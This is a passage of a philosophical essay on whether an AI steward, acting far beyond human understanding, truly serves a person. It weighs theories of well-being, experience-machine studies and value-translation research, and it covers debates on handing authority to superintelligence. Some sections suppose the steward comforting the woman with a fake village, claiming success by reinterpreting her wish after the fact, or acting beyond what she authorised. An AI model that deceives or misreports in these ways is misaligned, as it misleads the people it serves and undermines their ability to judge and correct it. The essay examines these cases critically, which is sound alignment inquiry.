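# Can Outcomes Count as Serving Someone Who No Longer Understands Them?

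## The question and the ways of not understanding

People often act for others who understand little of what is done for them. Doctors treat patients who could not name the drug, lawyers draft wills full of phrases their clients skip over, and parents decide for children too young to be asked. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over when such help really serves the person who receives it, but they have mostly assumed that somebody understands it. If the patient cannot follow the treatment, another doctor can. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt. A superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might act well for people when no human could follow what it did or say what resulted. The question is whether it would then be serving them.

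Two Cambridge philosophers, Price and Vold, raised a version of this question when AI systems could still do only single tasks, such as playing chess. They wrote that even if we get powerful machines to aim at the right things, another difficulty remains, which they called the destination problem. People whom such machines guide well may have given up their autonomy, which is running their lives by their own judgement, and may live in "a well-curated moral zoo" without noticing the fences. Price and Vold worried more about freedom than about understanding, but the two are closely related, because it is hard to object to limits one doesn't notice.

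### Agnes and her steward

Suppose that Agnes, a seventy-year-old in a hill village, has an AI steward that looks after her affairs. It is far more capable than any human, does not deceive her, and does not harm her interests to pursue aims of its own. Whether she could ever know all this about it is a hard question, but we can assume it for now.

Agnes has a wasting disease of the nerves. The steward cures it with a course of injections designed for her alone. No physician can explain why the injections work, and even specialists can't follow the steward's explanation for long. But Agnes can feel her hands again. She wanted to be well, and she can see that she is. This is a case of *opaque means*, in which the person recognises the result as what they wanted but cannot understand how it came about.

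Agnes had also asked the steward to keep her village alive, because the young people were leaving and the school had closed. Some years later it reports that the village is alive and doing well. Agnes finds no school, no market day, few of the old houses, and neighbours who spend their days on things she can't make sense of. The steward tells her that what she cared about in the village has survived these changes, and that nothing else would have saved it. She looks again and still cannot see it. Here the outcome is *unrecognisable*, meaning that the steward tells her it is what she wanted, but she cannot see that it is.

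Finally, the steward secures something for her that it cannot describe to her. It is not health, company or peace of mind, or a better form of any of these, and the steward withdraws every comparison it tries as misleading. No lessons would help her understand it. This is an *outcome beyond one's concepts*, a result that nobody can describe in any terms the person has or could learn. The outcome has to stay unspecified here because a human writer cannot give an instance of an option that humans could not have dreamed of. The computer scientist Conitzer makes this point in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* before turning to ants instead.

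The cases differ in what Agnes can use to judge the outcome. She can test the cure herself by picking up a cup. With the village, she has a clear idea of what she was asking for and concludes that she did not get it, so she and the steward disagree. They cannot disagree about the nameless good, because she has no view of her own about it.

The boundaries are not sharp, however, because whether Agnes recognises the result depends partly on what she knows about the method. If she learned that the injections worked by wiping out ten years of her memory, she might well say that this was not the cure she had wanted. Someone who lacks a concept may also still be able to acquire it. A stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* is an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he stays, with no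 conception of what those lives would be like. His life might have gone better outside. A month in the garden would give him the idea he lacks, but Agnes has no similar way to learn what she is missing.

### How people come to lose understanding

Saying that Agnes "no longer understands" implies that she once did. She knew what a thriving village looked like, and she had wishes for hers that the steward could follow. The phrase fits the nameless good only loosely, because she never understood that good. She has lost her understanding of a life that now includes it.

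Agnes can lose her understanding because her mind fails, as in dementia, or because the world changes until her ideas no longer fit it, though her mind is as good as ever. Guardianship law deals mainly with failing minds, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to the second case. Someone with advanced dementia often cannot say what troubles her. In the second case, Agnes can still argue, refuse and complain, and she remains competent in everything except the matters she no longer understands.

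A loss of understanding may be temporary or permanent, and a person may choose it or have it forced on her. A patient who accepts an anaesthetic chooses a few hours without understanding, but nobody chooses dementia. An engineer who retires and stops reading the journals has, in a sense, chosen to fall behind in her field, and she could catch up if she wanted to. These differences affect what a helper should do in the meantime. If the person will regain her understanding, the helper can often wait and ask her.

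The world can change so much that people's ideas no longer fit it. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes how this happened to the Crow, a people of the western United States who gave up their hunting life under pressure and entered a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Crow life had centred on hunting buffalo and on the wars that kept the hunting grounds open, as the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) explains in *A Different Kind of Courage*, his review of the book. A warrior won honour by planting a stick in the ground before the enemy and then holding that line or dying. On the reservation he could no longer even fail at this, because nothing he did with a stick would count as an attempt. Lear compares a diner who orders a buffalo burger and hears that the last buffalo is dead with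 someone in a future without restaurants, where "ordering" has lost its meaning, as planting the stick had for the Crow.

The Crow chief, Plenty Coups, reported a dream that foretold the end of the old life but promised that the Crow would survive if they watched others and learned. Because of the dream, he led the tribe into farming, hoping that their way of life would continue in some form nobody could yet describe. Lear calls this hope radical because it is for a good that those who hope for it "as yet lack the appropriate concepts" to understand. Agnes's situation is similar, both with the village and with the nameless good. But "as yet" implies that the concepts might be learned later, and Plenty Coups meant the Crow to learn. He urged the young to go to university, arguing that white people could not use knowledge against the Crow once the Crow had it too.

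Taylor concludes from this history that a programme from outside can help only if it supports a project that the group itself has taken up. He adds that outsiders readily come to believe they are doing people a favour by breaking up the life they had. This seems to count against the steward's work on the village. But one main reason Taylor gives for the failure of such programmes is that those who run them fail to imagine the lives of the people they mean to help, and the steward might imagine Agnes's life very well. We cannot learn from the Crow case whether an outsider who understood everything would still be missing something.

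At the end of 2026, this kind of loss, in which minds stay intact but the world moves beyond them, makes the question a practical one. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems. Many of them think it should, because refusing would become irrational or even unethical once AI did demonstrably better. Alexandr Wang of Meta, writing after Anthropic made a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics, rejected any such "handover", which means giving AI lasting control over society's direction. Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns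 against handing human control over to AI*. Days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In the hopeful version of handover that Teslo (2026) describes and criticises in *Handing over humanity*, people live in comfort but no longer decide their civilisation's direction, which would put everyone more or less in Agnes's place.

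### What serving someone can mean

When a plumber mends the pipe that Agnes asked him to mend, he does something good for her, gives her what she wants, and has the standing (the right to act on her behalf) to do it. We can call any of these "serving" her, and we usually don't need to say which we mean because they occur together. But one can easily occur without the others, even when no AI is involved.

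A clear example is *Mohr v. Williams*, which reached Minnesota's supreme court in 1905. A patient in St. Paul had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her right ear was less diseased than he had expected and that her left was worse. Her family doctor, who was in the room, confirmed the diagnosis, and the surgeon operated on the left ear. She sued, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50, but the trial judge thought the sum excessive and ordered a new trial. In the supreme court, Judge Brown accepted that the operation was skilful and "of a generally beneficial nature", but held that it was still an assault if the patient had not authorised it and no emergency excused it.

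The case is an imperfect example, because the patient said the operation had badly damaged her hearing. But Brown's reasoning assumed that it had helped her. He wrote that a jury should consider both the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith when setting her damages. The benefit could reduce the damages without giving the surgeon the right to operate.

Trustees show a different split. Suppose a trustee controls a young man's inheritance under his grandmother's will and refuses him money for a racehorse. The refusal is within her rights and, we can assume, good for him, but it is the opposite of what he wants. If she then invests the money carefully and the market collapses, she has acted with full standing but done him no good.

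A man meddles in his sister's quarrel with a friend. Without telling his sister, he writes to the friend in her name and brings about the reconciliation she had been hoping for. She has what she wanted and is better off. She may also be furious when she finds out, and with reason, because he had no right to write the letter.

Agnes's steward could be in any of these positions. Agnes asked for the cure. She also asked for the village, but it is doubtful whether her request covers what the steward did to it, just as it is doubtful whether consent for one ear covers the other. She never asked for the nameless good, and could not have.

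### What makes a life go well

Whether a result is good for Agnes depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The "for" matters because something can be good without being good for the thing that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Theories of well-being are usually classified as hedonist, desire or objective-list theories. The table adds two common variants.

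| Theory | What makes a life go well for the person |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experience and freedom from unpleasant experience, and nothing else |
| Desire theory | Getting what one desires, whether or not one ever feels satisfied |
| Idealised preferences | Getting what one would want for oneself if fully informed and reasoning well |
| Objective-list theory | Having certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship or perhaps autonomy, even if one neither wants nor enjoys them |
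| Hybrid theory | Having such goods, provided that one also wants or enjoys them |

These are theories of benefit, and by themselves they imply nothing about who may do what to whom. As the encyclopedia's entry points out, someone can consistently believe that certain goods improve people's lives whether they like it or not, and also that nobody may ever interfere with another person for that person's own good. On some interpretations, John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal, came close to holding this view. So even if the steward had the correct theory of well-being and was right that the nameless good makes Agnes's life better, it would remain an open question whether the steward was entitled to get it for her.

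## If a life is as good as it feels

Hedonism requires less of Agnes than any other theory of well-being. It counts only her experience, so someone who wants to benefit her only has to improve how her days feel.

In the standard form of the theory, we multiply the intensity of each pleasure by how long it lasts, do the same for each pain, and subtract the total pain from the total pleasure. The best life is the one with the highest result. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, a doctoral thesis that defends hedonism, calls the units of pleasure hedons and the units of pain dolors. We have no instrument for measuring these units, but we make rough comparisons of this kind whenever we decide that a holiday was worth the flight.

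Suppose the steward can offer Agnes two ways to spend her next twenty years. In one, she runs her own affairs and can follow nearly everything that happens to her. In the other, the steward arranges her life for reasons she can't grasp, and her days are more pleasant, except for about an hour a day when she feels lost. The table uses invented numbers to divide up her sixteen waking hours.

| Feeling | Units per hour | Life she follows | Managed life |
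|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | +3 | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Mild contentment | +1 | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Distress | −3 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| **Total for the day** | | **20** | **30** |

Over twenty years, the life she understands totals 146,000 units and the managed life 219,000, so she would need thirty years of the first to match twenty of the second. Her bewilderment counts because it is unpleasant. If it grew from one hour a day to three and a half, replacing contented hours, the two lives would tie. But her lack of understanding doesn't count in itself, so the steward could raise her total as much by stopping her from minding as by explaining things.

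If we judge lives by adding up how they feel, a creature like an oyster, with hardly any consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain, will have a better life than any human if it lives long enough. Kraut (2024) takes this notorious example from the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. At a hundredth of a unit a day, the oyster would match the total for Agnes's managed years after 60,000 years. Most people find this hard to accept, though a hedonist can reply that we are bad at imagining such lengths of time.

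### What Agnes gains

On this view, the steward benefits Agnes in all three cases if each leaves her feeling better than she otherwise would. The injections gave her back the pleasure of using her hands, and that pleasure counts just as much even though no physician can explain them. Her disappointment with the village counts against the steward's work for as long as she feels it. But if her days there are still more pleasant than they would have been in an emptying village, she is better off, whether or not this is still her village.

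A hedonist has to say that the nameless good is good for Agnes only if it changes how she feels. If it does, she already understands what makes it good, because she knows what feeling better is, even if the pleasure is of a new kind and she doesn't know what causes it. Hedonism therefore allows something she has no concept of to benefit her, as long as its value to her isn't wholly beyond her concepts too.

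Because the test requires only a capacity to feel, it also covers those who never understood much or no longer do. A nurse who warms a bottle benefits a baby who has no idea what milk is. A vet benefits a lame horse by treating it, and a carer benefits a man with advanced dementia by playing dance music that visibly cheers him up. Anyone who makes understanding a condition of benefit has to explain these cases away, which gives hedonism a real advantage. But the cases don't show that feeling is all that matters even for babies and horses, let alone for Agnes.

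### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether anything matters besides how a life feels. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You would think and feel that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly between choices. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

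Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, and suggested three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. And the machine would confine us to a reality that people had made, with nothing deeper behind it.

He then imagined other machines to meet these complaints. A transformation machine would turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced. He found them disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". Agnes's steward is much more like the result machine than the tank, since it really does cure her and change the village. If Nozick is right about the result machine, contact with reality is not enough to answer his worry.

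In a second version, from 1989, the machine runs for life and friendly beings from another galaxy operate it. Nozick also specified that the question is whether life in the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than torture. He also objected to judging a life by its total happiness, since most of us would rather have a life that gets happier than one that gets sadder, even when both contain the same amount of happiness.

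A majority against the machine would not refute hedonism by itself, because people can want things that do nothing for their well-being. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, says she would refuse because she would want to know what became of the people she loves, whether or not knowing was good for her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. It therefore depends on there being no better explanation of why they refuse.

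### Asking people who are already inside

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested a rival explanation by reversing the question. In his story, which Buscicchi reprints, a man tells you that your whole life so far has come from an experience machine, and that someone plugged you in by mistake. You can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life. De Brigard varied what that real life was like and gave each version to 24 students (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) gives results for two of the versions. 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco.

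De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People who think they live in reality want to stay there, and people who imagine that they live in a machine often want to stay in it too. If contact with reality had motivated them, far more should have left for Monaco. But the bias can't explain why the share who stayed fell from 87 to 50 per cent, since the status quo was the same in both versions. The quality of the life on offer evidently also mattered. Choosing to stay didn't imply that machine life is best, because, as Hawkins points out, the machine in De Brigard's story had given people an ordinary life with good and bad in it, not the most pleasant life possible.

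Dan Weijers ran larger tests on first-year philosophy and marketing students. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he first gave Nozick's own story to 79 of them, and 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. About a third of those who refused the machine seemed to be ignoring the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers did no better than laypeople in a study by Guido Löhr that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In that study, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

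Weijers then wrote a story meant to remove these distortions. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and will not remember choosing. Of 77 students, 55 per cent said the machine would be best for him.

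Support for the machine therefore rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and Boris's. Weijers used intermediate versions to measure how much each change to the story contributed. Tidying the story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting the past evenly between machine and reality added another 12. Only the even split removes the status quo directly, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens its influence too. On these figures, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 of the 40 points.

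Some of what looks like bias may also be sensible. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who decline to leave a machine may be holding on to friends and surroundings that they have reason to value. Weijers later asked 140 American adults whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them, and 42 per cent said yes. He told another 101 that their family and friends had already gone into separate machines, where nobody could reach them, and 68 per cent of this group said yes. Weijers (2019), *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that people matter to us more than reality does. That is a problem for Nozick, but it doesn't help hedonism much either, because wanting to keep one's actual friends is different from wanting the feelings they produce.

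Boris's machine life was also much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could still choose the machine for him. Rowland therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality. Status quo bias can't explain this, since Boris had again spent half his life in the machine and half in reality.

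Buscicchi objects that Rowland made reality a "freebie". If Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality, even someone nearly certain of hedonism should choose it, in case reality has some value after all. This seems right, so Rowland's 90 per cent is weak evidence of how much people think reality is worth. Buscicchi also complains that nobody could answer that the two lives were equally good, but this matters less, because only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

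Even the choice of device affects the answers. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes nearly all experience pleasant, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how someone feels about the world but leaves her living in it, as the steward leaves Agnes living in her village. Given these studies, nobody can claim that almost everyone rejects hedonism on reflection. But the studies don't support hedonism either, since most of the results also fit the view that pleasure is one important good among several.

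### Taking pleasure in something

Some hedonists define pleasure differently. The philosopher Fred Feldman distinguishes sensory pleasure, which is a feeling, from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* gives the example of Tom, who is pleased to be living in Massachusetts. Feldman thinks this attitude is what makes a life good, so a warm bath counts only because the bather is pleased to be having those sensations.

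If well-being consists of attitudinal pleasure, some understanding becomes necessary again. Tom, for example, can't be pleased about living in Massachusetts unless he has some idea of Massachusetts. Agnes can be pleased that her hands work without knowing why they do. But she can't be pleased that her village is thriving while she believes it isn't, though she may enjoy a neighbour's company or the view from her window. She also can't be pleased about the nameless good, because she can't form the thought of it. At most, she can be pleased with some feeling it gives her.

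How much someone must understand to have well-being depends on how much thought the attitude takes. If it takes a lot, babies and many animals will have little or no well-being, and hedonism loses one of its main attractions. If welcoming a sensation as it comes is enough, babies can have well-being, but nearly everything the steward might do to Agnes could also count as serving her. In a related objection, Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything, and suggests that Feldman should say that the attitude itself has a feel.

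Someone can also be pleased about something that isn't true. Tom would be just as pleased if he had crossed into Connecticut without noticing.

### Comforting deceptions

So far the steward has been honest with Agnes, which is why she spends an hour a day feeling lost. Suppose it instead builds a convincing copy of the old village, with a school bell and a market day, and lets her believe the young people came home. If her hour of distress becomes an hour of mild contentment, her daily total rises from 30 to 34. A hedonist who considers only her well-being must say the lie is better for her than the truth. If the steward could make the honest life equally pleasant, the hedonist would rank the two lives equally.

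Everyday cases raise the same problem. Nozick describes a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family. He never finds out that critics snicker behind his back, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our children, however pleasant it was. Hawkins adapts a cleaner case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily to a hundred. Her twin, Polly, is put into an experience machine at birth and has exactly the same experiences, so a hedonist has to call the two lives equally good.

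Some philosophers accept this. According to Theunissen, Kraut denies that whether your friends actually care for you affects how good your life is. Ordinary opinion is less opposed to this view than one might expect. In an early study by the philosopher Dan Haybron, described in *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), people said that a man with wildly false beliefs about how well his life was going was happy but lacked well-being. But *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) reports a series of studies in which even judgements about "doing well" and having a "good life" depended far more on a person's state of mind than on outward conditions.

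Other hedonists try to explain away the intuition that Polly is worse off. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we are making a moral judgement without noticing it, because the person in the real world does some good and the person in the machine does none. That may well affect our view of Polly. This explanation works less well for Nozick's deceived man, who may have done as much for other people as anyone, and whose life still seems to have gone badly for him.

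A more practical reply is that truth is useful. People with false beliefs make bad decisions, and they suffer when they find out. We may have learned to dislike deception for this reason, and still dislike it in imaginary cases where it does no harm. This is sound advice for dealing with ordinary human helpers, because lies come out and liars misjudge what we can bear. But the hedonist's practical case for honesty weakens as the helper becomes more capable, so it gives Agnes little protection. If her steward never let the secret slip, and made all the decisions her false beliefs might spoil, the truth would no longer be of much use to her.

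Feldman has also described a version of hedonism that gives less weight to pleasure taken in falsehoods. Life in the fake village then counts as less good, but only because this version allows two lives that feel exactly the same to differ in how good they are.

If Polly's life is worse than Molly's, Hawkins explains, the reason might be that Polly didn't get what she wanted, such as a trip to Japan. Or it might be that she doesn't know the truth about her own life. The two usually go together. But in Agnes's real village, if the steward is right that what she cared about has survived, she has what she wanted and doesn't know it.

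## If what counts is getting what one wants

On the plain desire theory, if Agnes wanted her village to live and it is alive, that makes her life go better, whatever she thinks of the village. Shaw (2020) argues in *Desire and Satisfaction* that the word "satisfaction" covers several distinct ideas. Desire theorists normally mean only that the world is as the person wants it to be, even if she never finds out.

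The theory is appealing partly because it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood adds that most desire theorists give stronger desires more weight and count only things that people want for their own sake. For example, a skier who wants snow in the mountains for her holiday, but has to cancel the trip, gains nothing when it snows.

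The second detail makes opaque means easy to deal with. Agnes wanted the injections only because she wanted to be able to use her hands again. Now she can, so a desire theorist has no reason to ask whether anyone understands the injections.

The nameless good is harder for a desire theory to account for, because Agnes could never have wanted it. People do benefit from things they hadn't thought of wanting. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) describes his wife unexpectedly massaging his shoulders while he worked, and says he wanted the sensations as soon as he noticed them. If the nameless good gave Agnes a feeling, she could want more of that feeling in the same way, but then the feeling, not the nameless good, would benefit her. She might also wish generally for whatever is best for her. This doesn't help, because on a desire theory what is best for her depends on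 what she wants, so the wish refers back to itself.

### The stranger on the train

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gave the best-known objection to the plain theory. Suppose he meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again. The stranger later recovers, and Parfit never hears of it. On the plain theory the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. (The train comes from an earlier chapter of the same book, *Reasons and Persons*.)

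In *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, Lukas accepts that the recovery benefits Parfit. Most other desire theorists try to restrict which desires count. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, and illustrated this with two exiles who can never get news of their children. The first simply wants his children's lives to go well, and if an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for him. The second tried hard to be a good parent, but his children's lives go wrong partly because of his mistakes. He has failed at one of the things he most wanted to do, so his life has gone worse, although he will never know it.

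Agnes resembles the first exile if she merely wished the village well, but she is closer to the second if she had spent thirty years trying to keep its school open. But the restriction seems to exclude too much. Some people want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems good for them even though it isn't about their lives.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes counting only what a person wants for her own sake. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his, and her winning benefits him only in the second case. Barrett treats this difference as a basic feature of desires and doesn't analyse it further. One may wish for more explanation, but the difference is familiar enough. The proposal has an odd consequence for Agnes. If she wanted the village to live for the sake of the people in it, its survival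 does nothing for her well-being, even if she recognised it at once and even though the steward did what she asked.

### Knowing that one has it

In his 2006 paper, Heathwood instead argues that the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit because Parfit doesn't know about it. On his theory, a person benefits when she wants something for its own sake and believes, at the same time, that she has it. The size of the benefit equals the strength of the desire. Believing that she lacks what she wants is bad for her by the same amount, and the value of her life is the sum of these benefits and harms.

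In the official version of this theory, the belief can be false, though Heathwood describes how to add a truth requirement. Forrester (2023) argues in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* that truth is essential. On this view, Agnes benefits only while she wants something to be true, it is true, and she is consciously aware of both.

Suppose that Agnes's wish for the village has a strength of 8, and that an unsatisfied wish counts against her by the same amount. If we assume for now that the steward is right about the real village, the theories give these results.

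| Situation | Plain theory | Belief is enough (Heathwood) | Awareness of the fact (Forrester) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The village has survived and Agnes can see that it has | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| The village has survived, but Agnes believes it hasn't | +8 | −8 | No benefit |
| The village has died, and a convincing copy deceives her | −8 | +8 | No benefit |

The second row is the case of the unrecognisable village. The plain theorist compares the wish with the village and counts a gain because they match. Heathwood compares the wish with what Agnes believes and counts a loss of the same size. Forrester checks both and concludes that Agnes gains nothing, because she isn't aware that she has what she wanted.

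In the third row, Heathwood's theory gives the same verdict on the copy as hedonism, as he would expect. He thinks that being pleased about something consists in wanting it and believing that one has it, so the best desire theory and the best hedonism are the same theory. Forrester objects that people would then do well to deceive themselves whenever that was easier than getting what they want. The objection is more serious when a steward is involved, since changing Agnes's mind about the village is probably much easier than saving it.

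Agnes could also take the steward's word. It doesn't lie to her, and if she came to believe that the village was alive, her −8 on Heathwood's theory would become +8. Forrester's theory requires more, because a person must be aware of the thing in the same guise in which she wanted it. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and wants not to kiss Clark Kent. When she kisses Superman, she is aware of getting what she wanted, but she doesn't know that she has also kissed Kent. If the steward is right, Agnes has looked every morning at what she wanted without recognising it. Lois can learn the truth from one sentence, "Kent is Superman", because she knows him in both guises. Agnes has a clear idea of the village she wanted, but she can't make sense of what her neighbours do, so being told that this is that village would tell her very little.

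It is unclear whether people must know they have got what they want in order to benefit from it. Forrester imagines someone who has everything she wants but believes, on excellent though misleading evidence, that she has none of it. She is miserable every day, and it is hard to accept that her life is going perfectly. But many people think that a spouse's secret affair would harm them even if they never found out. The stranger's case doesn't settle the question, since Heathwood finds it plausible that Parfit benefits if he hears of the recovery, while Barrett thinks he seems no better off even then.

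Plain desire theorists can say instead that we nearly always want to know whether we have what we want. Forrester attributes a reply of this kind to the philosopher Xiang Yu. If Agnes's wish to know that her village is alive has a strength of 5, she gains 8 from its survival, loses 5 because she doesn't know, and is 3 better off. Forrester answers with a dog that wants its owner home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know, but it seems no better off until it finds her. This is a good objection to treating awareness as just another thing people want, but Agnes has the concept and wants to know. For her, the intermediate result seems about right, and it also explains why a secret affair could be bad for someone who never hears of it.

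### When nothing matches the wish

The argument so far assumes that the steward is right and the village is alive. Agnes formed her wish in terms of a school, a market day and families she knew. The steward describes the village in other terms, and no one can say that she got what she wanted without connecting the two descriptions.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies the same problem in machines. It considers a program whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. Suppose we tell the program to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The program then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and have no sharp boundaries. Its new model may not include atoms at all, and it can no longer use its goal to decide what to do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology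 is the set of things a model treats as existing.

His solution is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one. Let U(o) be the value that the agent gave to an old state o, and let φ(o|n) be the degree, between 0 and 1, to which a new state n corresponds to o. The value of the new state is then

V(n) = Σ φ(o|n) × U(o),

where we add up over all the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model to the new, and has a computer search for the pair of maps that makes the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. For example, suppose the agent moves left from some state in the new model. Translating that state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating the prediction back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent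 will see. The computer calculates each mismatch using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and minimizes the total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believed the corridor had four squares and wanted to stand on the one at the right end. It could see only whether it was at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learned there were five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end with the old end on the same side, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other square was worth 0.

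The result would be less tidy if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the old second square. Under the same map, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. On the middle square, the agent would have only half of what it wanted even if it knew exactly where it was standing, because the old goal doesn't fit the new corridor precisely.

Even the original goal is open to another reading. In the old corridor, the right end was also the square three steps from the left end, but in the new corridor these are different squares. De Blanc finds it most natural to go to the right end, but he admits that one might, less naturally, stop a step short of it. Learning more about the corridor couldn't settle which square the agent had wanted, because it had never needed to choose between them. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, ad hoc and impractical for large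 models, and a village is far more complicated than a corridor.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) describes the difficulty from the perspective of the person an AI is trying to help. Most of the things we care about, such as whether another person is happy, are "latent variables" in our model of the world, meaning that we infer them rather than observe them. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us. But what we want is defined in terms of our own model, which may include things that don't exist.

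Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing a helper does can count as making them happy. Wentworth contrasts this with the concept of a tree, which describes a pattern found all over the Earth. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that examining one tree tells you about others. A helper that relies on the person's model of the world may therefore make wrong predictions, but if it uses its own model, the things she wants may not be defined in it.

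Asking her to choose doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that they want killings kept out of the news. If it asks them to rank its possible actions instead, they may have no idea what those actions would involve, just as a premodern thinker would have had no idea what genetic engineering involved.

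### Translating a wish or replacing it

The steward's case would be stronger if a village's thriving were, like a tree, a real pattern that others could find too. But several real patterns might have occurred together in the old village. Children went to the school, the same families stayed for generations, and everyone turned out when a barn caught fire. Suppose only the habit of helping one another has survived, in a form Agnes can't recognise. That pattern is real, but that doesn't mean it was the one she wanted.

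Her reasons for wanting something can sometimes settle which translation of her wish is correct. If she wanted a school only because it brought people together, a village that brings people together without one can still satisfy her wish, but not if she wanted to hear children in the lane. Sometimes she will have had no further reason, and then, as with the corridor, there may be no fact about which translation is correct. One could ask what she would say if she understood everything, but that appeals to her informed desires rather than the ones she has.

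The timing of the translation matters too, because a steward that waited to see what had survived before deciding what Agnes had really cared about could almost always report success. De Blanc's method rules this out, because the map depends on the structure of the two models and not on which outcomes are easy to bring about. With a village, the steward could say beforehand, in words that Agnes understands, what would count as failure, such as people there no longer coming when a neighbour calls for help. If it can't name any such result, there is little reason to think it is still pursuing her wish and not a new one of its own.

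Some wishes may have no acceptable translation, and the Crow warrior's wish to plant his stick had none once he lived on the reservation. A helper who found him another source of pride might have done him good, but would not have given him what he had wanted.

### Wanting to understand it, or to do it oneself

Someone who sits down with a crossword wants to solve it herself, so a friend who writes in the answers spoils it for her. Parfit's second exile had this kind of wish, since he wanted to be a successful parent and not just to have children who did well.

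A result that someone can't understand can't satisfy her wish to understand it. If Agnes is a retired nurse, she may badly want to know why the injections work. On the plain theory, she gains from the use of her hands and loses something because she can't follow the explanation, but the gain is probably much larger. If she isn't curious about why they work, she loses nothing by not understanding. So on this theory, understanding matters exactly as much as the person wants it.

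When people want to do something themselves, a capable helper can defeat that wish by doing it for them. Suppose Agnes had wanted the villagers to keep their own village alive. The steward would then frustrate her wish to the extent that it did the work in their place. She did ask for its help, and people sometimes achieve things through others. A mayor who commissions a bridge can fairly claim some credit, because she chose the design and could tell a good bridge from a bad one. But Agnes chose only the general aim, and she can't judge the result. To satisfy her wish, the steward would have to hold back, perhaps by teaching the villagers or doing only what they could take over, and accept a greater risk that the village dies.

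### Learning to want less

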